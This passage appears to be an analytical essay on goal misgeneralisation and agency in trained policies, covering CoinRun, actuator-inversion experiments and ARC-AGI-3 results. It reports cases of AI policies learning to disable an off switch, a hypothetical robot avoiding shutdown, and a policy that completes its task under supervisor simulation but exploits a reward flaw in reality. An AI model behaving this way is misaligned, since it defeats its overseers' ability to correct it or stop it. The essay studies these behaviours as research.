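Both papers are old for this field, and each CoinRun training run took only about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. Researchers still use the concept, but they differ in how literally they take it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the CoinRun agent as having learned the goal of reaching the end of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) more cautiously describes policies that "behave as if in pursuit of the proxy goal", where a proxy is a substitute that correlated with the intended goal in training. Only the first, literal description contradicts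 the claim that frozen policies have no goals.

### The coin and the heater

The CoinRun agent is like the mouse that always goes right, after someone has moved the cheese. The reward has moved, but the agent's actions have the same effects as before. Pressing "right" still moves the character right, so the agent can still get past obstacles. Reversing a heater, by contrast, changes the effect of the thermostat's actions, so the thermostat can no longer control the temperature.

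The CoinRun agent and a reversed on/off thermostat can both reliably reach a definite end state. On a cold day, the reversed thermostat brings the room to the same final temperature from every starting point, the lowest that the machine can hold. The difference is in how they get there. The CoinRun agent acts differently in different levels, depending on what is in the way, and still ends up on the right. The reversed thermostat keeps sending the same command. If the weather turns milder, the room settles at a higher temperature, and the thermostat does nothing to bring it back down.

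Sommerhoff and Nagel hold that a system has a goal if it compensates for disturbances. The CoinRun agent does this when it jumps over obstacles, which is enough on their view to call it misdirected. A defender of the adaptation criterion will reply that the agent is following a fixed rule when it jumps, just as a thermostat is when it switches on the heating in a cold room. That is true, so anyone who attributes a goal to the CoinRun agent because it compensates for disturbances should attribute one to a working thermostat too.

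However, the difference doesn't show that the reversed thermostat's failure is a capability failure, because nothing it does in the reversed room suggests that it still has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees.

Researchers treat the closest cases in trained systems as capability failures. When Shah and colleagues flipped an agent's view of its world, the agent got stuck, which they gave as an example of capabilities failing to generalise. Flipping the view can reverse the sign of the feedback loop, as Sperry did by rotating frogs' eyes. In slides on their experiment, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with an agent whose images have the wrong contrast.

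But applied literally, Shah and colleagues' definition makes the thermostat a case of goal misgeneralisation, unless we refuse to count driving the room away from 20 degrees as a goal. Its behaviour fits that goal, yet by this definition it is capable of holding 20 degrees, because someone could often correct its sign in a moment. Shah and colleagues seem to accept this kind of result, since an appendix to their paper counts a model with wrong-signed weights as goal misgeneralisation. This is a problem for the definition, because a sign error is quick to correct even when it completely disables the system.

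Under the adaptation criterion, this puzzle doesn't arise because none of these cases counts as an agent, but the criterion then doesn't help predict how differently they behave. In a new level, the CoinRun agent will probably get past obstacles it has never met and reach the far right, while the agent with the flipped view will probably make no progress. Langosco and colleagues argue that the first kind of failure may be more dangerous, because a system that capably pursues the wrong objective can reach arbitrarily bad states.

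Making a policy more skilled also affects the two failures differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with a policy that plans using two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that predicts the reward for those outcomes. Predicting outcomes better should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, it can also make the policy more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

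### Giving the goal to the training process

Kenton and colleagues would include the training process in the system, and the policy in CoinRun depends heavily on that process. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin.

But if the goal belongs to the training process, it is hard to call the goal wrong. Training rewarded only coins, and it produced a policy that ran to the right because the coin was at the end of every training level. The larger system therefore had the intended goal but lacked the information to build a policy that shared it. That is a capability failure, and this description no longer includes the wrong goal that the researchers set out to explain.

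Giving the training process better levels, or a better way of using them, is still a good fix. "Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret" takes the second approach. Ordinary training optimises for average reward. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in one level out of 1,000, and a policy that always runs right misses it there. The policy loses a reward of 10 in that level but only 0.01 on average, so slightly imperfect training may never correct the mistake.

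Regret is the gap between the best reward a policy could get in a level and the reward it does get. Minimax regret training tries to make the largest such gap as small as possible. The policy that always runs right has a maximum regret of 10, the same as a policy that never gets a coin. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In simulated grids, existing regret-based methods were also more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they didn't always find a minimax regret policy. No such method can help if every available level has the coin on the right, because running right then has no regret.

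These points apply to the next policy to be trained. Someone already using a frozen policy needs to predict where it will go when the coin is moved, and they would predict wrongly if they assumed it would pursue the training process's goal of getting coins.

### Lowering the standard for goals

A second response is to let frozen policies have goals in a weaker sense, as both founding papers do. The CoinRun agent then has the goal of going right, at least across the levels where people have tested it. From that goal, we can correctly predict that it will run past the coin, and engineers can see that teaching it to jump better would only get it to the wrong place more reliably.

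The weaker sense is less useful for deciding what to do instead. A misdirected system needs a new target, but the CoinRun network has no setting for its target that could be changed. "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" proposes looking for internally represented goals, which include learned reward models and other learned representations that play a similar role. If researchers found one, they might be able to change it directly. In CoinRun, the critic would have been an obvious place to look, but it would have misled them, because it assigned high value to the wall that the policy ran straight through.

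In some systems, an engineer may not need to decide whether a failure is one of goals or of capabilities before fixing it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and plan how to reach them. It accepts the distinction between the two kinds of failure as a sensible description of behaviour, but doesn't build on it. Instead, it proposes improving the part that estimates whether the agent can reach a proposed target. This reduces capability failures, because it requires a better grasp of what the agent can do, and it also reduces goal failures by helping the agent reject problematic targets.

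A claim that a policy has a goal in the weaker sense must also be limited to specified conditions. Behaviour that fits a goal in one set of conditions may not fit it in another, which is also the main limitation of MEG. CoinRun supports the claim that the agent goes right whatever the level looks like. Saying that the agent wants to be on the right further suggests that it would find another way there if its buttons stopped working. Moving the coin can't test that, because it doesn't change what the buttons do.

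### Describing only the behaviour

The remaining option is to reserve "agent" for systems that adapt and to describe only what other systems do. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to agents and unintended goals, but its question could be stated without those terms. The question is whether researchers can predict how a policy will behave in unfamiliar environments from how they trained it, including the order of the training stages. The paper covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests the policies from each in more than 250 new environments.

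A description of the CoinRun agent's behaviour leads to the same practical advice as before. The engineers should train the agent with coins in other places or keep it out of levels where the coin has moved.

However, a record of what the agent did in past levels isn't enough to predict what it will do in the next one. For that, the description has to generalise, perhaps to "it gets to the right-hand end past whatever is in the way". It then serves the same purpose as attributing a goal in the weaker sense. Not using the word "goal" still avoids suggesting that the policy would adapt, but a frozen policy's makers might also avoid the word so they don't have to admit that their system reliably moves toward an outcome they didn't choose.

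The weaker notion of a goal therefore seems the most useful of the three for a policy already in use, as long as anyone applying that notion also says which changes the policy's behaviour has persisted through. The first response is better for deciding how to train the next policy.

Another possible repair is to stop freezing the policy. "CoinRun" describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward. It went back for the coin in a situation where the ordinary agent stayed stuck. But continued learning doesn't guarantee a better goal, because an agent that had settled on going right might just learn to do it faster.

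### Goalless doesn't mean harmless

A fixed controller can do serious damage without having any goal. Miswired steering on a Vega rocket caused the loss of two satellites, and we can explain that failure without supposing the rocket was aiming at anything. Langosco and colleagues write that the only risks from capability failures are accidents due to incompetence, but how bad such an accident is depends on what the system controls.

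A skilled frozen policy can also do things that we associate with having goals. The CoinRun agent avoids enemies in levels that it has never seen. If people often interrupted a robot during training, and interruptions reduced its reward, it might learn to avoid anyone who reached for its off switch. It could keep doing so after its parameters were frozen. The robot might not count as an agent under the adaptation criterion, but the person trying to switch it off would have the same problem either way. The reversed thermostat fails to resist its owner because its rule doesn't respond to the owner's approach, not because the rule is fixed.

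The criterion does support a narrower reassurance. If a policy really can't adapt, it won't find a new way to avoid the switch once the old way stops working. Engineers could rely on that only after checking that the policy has no memory that would let it change its approach while its parameters stay the same.

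## What can be learned by changing what a trained policy's actions do?

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun but left the controls unchanged. A test of the adaptation criterion would instead change the controls, for example by swapping the "left" and "right" buttons so that pressing "right" moves the character left, and then check whether the policy changes. How to interpret the result depends on whether the swap happens during or after training, and on whether the policy receives any input indicating the swap.

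### Four versions of the experiment

If the swap happens during training, the experiment tests the policy and the training process together. After training, the frozen policy can respond only through what it observes and remembers. The experimenter can announce the swap by adding an input that shows which way the buttons work. Without that input, the system has to infer this from the results of its actions.

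| When and how the buttons change | If the policy changes to suit | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| During training, announced | Training can produce a policy that uses the notice | Training was too short, or the learning algorithm ignores such changes |
| During training, unannounced | The policy and its training adapt together | The same two explanations |
| After training, announced | The frozen policy can use the notice | It may never have learned what the notice means |
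| After training, unannounced | The frozen policy can learn from the results of its actions | This shows little at first, but after enough evidence and time the policy probably can't adapt to this change |

The amount of evidence needed to detect a change depends on how reliable the controls are. If the buttons always work, one press reveals the swap. The mouse on ice needs longer, because it already slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Suppose that partway through a long run of moves, the experimenter changes the chance of going the intended way from 0.75 to 0.25. Each slip then multiplies the odds that the ice has changed by 3, and each successful move divides them by 3. If the mouse starts with odds of 1 to 99, it needs five more slips than successful moves before a change becomes the likelier explanation. That takes about 10 moves on average, and until then even a perfectly rational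 mouse may behave like the stuck one. After 100 moves, too little evidence is a much less plausible explanation for the stuck mouse's behaviour.

*Breaking the Grid* (2026) tested policies trained to steer through a maze by shuffling their actuators without warning or retraining. Both methods that had solved the original maze failed, which shows that their policies relied on the old connection between commands and movements. Whether they could have learned a new one depends on what they could remember, since a policy that keeps no record of past moves will fail however long the test lasts.

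The experimenter also has to choose a change that no single rule can handle. A fixed proportional controller copes with a wide range of heater strengths, so someone who varied only the strength might credit it with adapting. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) defines a stricter test called actuator inversion:

P^c(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, c·a).

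Here P is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The number c is either 1 or −1 and stays the same throughout an episode (one run of the task). If c is −1, every action has the effect its opposite used to have.

Suppose an episode has 20 moves, and half of all episodes are inverted. A policy that always makes the move that suits c = 1 gets every move right in normal episodes and every move wrong in inverted ones, an average of 50%. A policy that makes one move, observes the result and adjusts gets 20 right in normal episodes and 19 in inverted ones, an average of 97.5%. A rule that tolerates a range of conditions without adapting to them can't reach that score.

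### Which learning algorithms respond?

Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent because it adapts, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that some learning algorithms completely ignore certain changes. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* examines cases in which something, such as a supervisor's override or a damaged actuator, alters the policy's chosen action before it takes effect.

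In the model, P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that action a occurs in state s when the policy is π. Normally this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a. Even if a learning algorithm never observes P_A directly, we can ask which policy it learns under each version of P_A. An arrow between mechanism variables represents this kind of dependence.

Langlois and Everitt mainly compared four algorithms:

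- Q-learning estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the value of the next action the policy would choose, instead of the best one.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the next action that actually takes place.
- An evolution strategy tries variations of the whole policy and favours those that earn more reward.

The first three credit each reward to the action that took place, even if the policy chose another.

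The experiment closest to a sign reversal uses a machine with three arms, which pay 1, 0 and −1. The machine pulls each arm with a probability proportional to e^(−3π(a)), where π(a) is the policy's probability of choosing that arm, so it most often pulls the arms the policy is least likely to choose. If the policy always chooses the best arm, the machine pulls that arm 2% of the time and each of the others 49% of the time.

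| Algorithm | Chooses the arm that pays 1 | Chooses 0 | Chooses −1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa | 100% | 0% | 0% | −0.46 |
| REINFORCE | 51% | 49% | 0% | −0.54 |
| Evolution strategy | 2% | 33% | 65% | 0.55 |

Choosing arms at random would have averaged 0, so four of the five algorithms did worse than chance. REINFORCE directly adjusts action probabilities according to the reward that follows. Langlois and Everitt included it only in this experiment and left a full analysis of its behaviour to later work.

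Q-learning fails here because it doesn't account for how rarely choosing the first arm leads to pulling it. Everything it learns about the arms is true, including that pulling the first one gives a reward of 1. Langlois and Everitt prove that, whatever the modification, Q-learning ends up with the best policy for the unmodified environment as long as every action keeps taking place in every state. Virtual Sarsa does the same if its policy also settles on the actions with the highest estimated values.

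So the result can depend on what the algorithm records as its action. Suppose a thermostat uses Q-learning, and someone swaps the wires so that the command "heat" turns on the cooler. If the thermostat records what the machine did, it learns that heating is good for a cold room and keeps commanding "heat". If it records its own command, it learns that "heat" makes the room colder and stops sending it. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about one of their environments, where Q-learning would take the modification into account if it observed the original action instead of the modified one.

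An algorithm can also respond to some modifications but not others. In another environment, the policy first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. It can then complete its task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before letting the policy act in reality, a supervisor simulates it. If it exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor makes it abort the real task, which earns −3.

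| Algorithm | First choice | Action in simulation | Chosen action in reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the policy shown, and the expected rewards follow from the rules of the environment. A policy that chose reality and always completed the task would earn 1.8. With Empirical Sarsa, the supervisor affects the choice of where to go but not the choice of what to do there. The evolution strategy finds a policy that behaves well under simulation and exploits the flaw in reality, but it needs far more training data.

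Whether the policy and its training, taken together, adapt depends on both the algorithm and the change. Q-learning would still respond if the three arms swapped their rewards. If one kind of adaptation is enough for agency, the policy and its training still count as an agent, even though they don't adapt to some changes.

The blind spot can be useful. In a small grid where a supervisor might interrupt the policy on its way to a goal, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa didn't learn to disable the off switch, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did. But Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did worse in a second grid, where they learned to drink a bottle of whisky that gave a small reward and then made most later actions random. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers could deliberately use algorithms that ignore some features of the environment, because the resulting systems would be easier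 to control.

### Learning without changing the parameters

Some trained networks can adapt after their parameters are frozen. With in-context reinforcement learning, the network receives a record of earlier observations, actions and rewards, and its behaviour can improve as the record grows. Whether this counts as a new policy depends on the time span used to define a policy. The practical question is whether the network can adapt to a change that its training didn't include.

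Early in-context reinforcement learning systems often didn't generalise to new tasks, according to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025). One hypothesis is that they identified the most similar training task and acted as they would in it. Recent systems generalise better, and researchers don't yet know why.

A researcher could test this hypothesis by rearranging the buttons. Four buttons can control four directions in 24 ways, so the researcher could train a network on 20 of the arrangements and test it on the other four. Any two arrangements differ on at least two buttons, so a network that treats a new arrangement as the closest familiar one will get at least two directions wrong. A network that learns what each button does can get all four right.

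Success on the four new arrangements would not show how much further the ability extends. The network was trained to identify which button moves it in which direction, and it might fail if a button started moving an obstacle instead. Some systems are built to handle new sets of actions. The survey describes one approach that represents each action as a list of numbers and carries out the action whose numbers are closest to the network's output.

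### Games with unexplained controls

The games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) are now a large test of this ability for AI models. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo action and an action that selects a cell. The player isn't told the objective. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the player also has to discover what the controls do. In one game, later levels introduce controls that change several tiles at once.

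The score divides a human baseline by the number of actions the player took and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 40 gets about 6%. The official test stops a model after it takes five times as many actions as a typical human. A low score may therefore mean that a model learned the controls slowly rather than not at all.

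When the games came out in March 2026, the best model on the official leaderboard scored 0.5%. Scores have since risen greatly, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model has saved. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

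| Model | Results from | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September figure for the Standard harness comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and was measured on games that the foundation keeps mostly private. The Provider Adapter figure comes from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The December figures are less certain than the foundation's own results because they come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

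The gap between the two columns matters here because the harness changes what the model can retain from one move to the next without retraining it. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, well above its score at maximum effort with the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its context. Someone who had tested the model only without these settings might have concluded that its frozen weights prevented it from adapting.

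These results are good evidence that a system with frozen weights can learn unfamiliar controls. They are weaker evidence that it can recover from a reversal, because learning what a key does is different from discovering that its effect has changed. An old habit can interfere, as it did for Hershberger's chicks. To test recovery, an experimenter could wait until a model uses two keys reliably, swap their effects without notice, and count the moves it takes to recover.

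### What an adaptable agent must have learned

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system must have learned what causes what in its environment if it adapts well to enough changes. The theorem is about an agent that is told which change has happened but gets no further training, as in the announced test on a frozen policy.

The changes in the theorem are local interventions, which alter a variable in a way that depends only on that variable's own value. For example, an experimenter might force a variable to take one value or turn every yes into a no. Suppose the agent's regret, here the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy, stays below some limit δ under all such interventions and random choices between them. Then, in almost all environments that meet the theorem's assumptions, someone who knows the utility function could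 use the agent's policies to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model is exact if the regret is zero, and when the regret is small, the possible error grows in proportion to δ.

A weather forecaster gives a simple illustration. She says "rain" or "dry" and earns 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. On an ordinary day, the chance of rain is 20%. An experimenter who can control the weather announces that she will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now

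q + (1 − q) × 0.2,

which reaches one half when q = 0.375. A perfect forecaster switches from "dry" to "rain" at that point. Someone who sees only where she switches can work backwards and find that the ordinary chance of rain is 20%.

The forecaster's choices also show whether clouds cause rain or rain causes clouds. Suppose the experimenter first forces the sky to be cloudy. If clouds cause rain and raise its chance to 40%, the forecaster will switch at q = 0.17. If rain causes clouds, forcing the sky to be cloudy doesn't change the chance of rain, and she will still switch at q = 0.375. The proof also works by finding the mixtures of changes at which the best policy switches.

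If the forecaster is imperfect, an observer can infer her model less exactly. If her regret can be as high as 0.02, she may give the wrong forecast whenever the chance of rain is between 49% and 51%. The observer's estimate of the ordinary chance of rain could then be anywhere from about 18% to 22%.

Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one binary decision and two binary hidden variables. They recovered the causal graph and the probabilities from the agents' policies, measured how the errors varied with the regret limit, and compared the results with random guesses. The agents were simulated and their regret limit was known, so the experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't show that any particular trained network contains such a model.

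The theorem assumes that the best policy depends on the environment, since an agent whose best action is always the same doesn't need to know anything about the environment. It also assumes that the model includes all the common causes of its variables. "Almost all" excludes environments with finely balanced numbers, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies but never its average. The most important assumption here is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the utility by changing the environment. The forecaster meets this condition because her forecast doesn't affect the rain.

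The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, so it doesn't directly cover the CoinRun agent or a thermostat, which controls the room through the heater. It also doesn't cover changes to the agent's decision itself. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the result to agents that act on their environment, because the assumption is mostly there to simplify the proofs. They also expect agents that cope with a narrower range of changes to have learned some causal knowledge, though less than a full model.

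Where the theorem applies, it shows that the agent's policies carry the same information as a causal model of its environment. It doesn't show that the agent contains anything like a diagram of that environment, since an enormous table listing the right policy for every possible change would also satisfy the theorem. The result is still stronger than the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ashby proved in 1970. Richens and Everitt point out that the older theorem shows only that some best controller responds in a fixed way to the system's state, and such a response could be trivial. It doesn't show that every good controller must have a model of what it controls, though people often take it to mean that.

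### Which goal, and how much practice?

Passing the test doesn't show which goal a system has. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility that depends on the model's variables. For example, someone who wanted every forecast to be wrong could use the forecaster's knowledge of clouds and rain just as well.

Suppose a CoinRun policy with memory recovers quickly after someone swaps its buttons, and then runs past the coin to the end of the level. Under the adaptation criterion, we would have grounds to call it an agent. We would also have better grounds to call it misdirected than we had for the original policy, because it found a new way to go right when the old way stopped working. An experimenter can look for this result by swapping the buttons and moving the coin in the same test. Recovery after the swap shows whether the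 policy can adapt, and where it goes afterwards is evidence of what it is adapting for.

It is harder to find out whether a system practised the adaptation during training. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models had trained on many examples of its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning correctly matched numbers to the colours in the puzzles, although the prompt hadn't said which number stood for which colour. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones, so a system can't succeed by copying solutions from the public games. But outsiders can't check whether a company trained its model on thousands of similar games of its own.

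People can also do the adapting in advance. In a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed using other public games. In a different game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The high score reflects the researchers' strategy as well as the model's ability to learn.

I don't think practice is a reason to deny that a system is an agent, because a practised response can still depend on what the system's actions do. Weir and Phatak's operators had experienced many changes to their controls, and the ideal self-correcting thermostat recovers from a reversal because somebody designed it to. But practice limits what we can infer from a success. If a robot has trained with its left and right motors swapped, its recovery from that fault is weak evidence of how it will behave when one motor runs at half speed and the other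 responds a second late.
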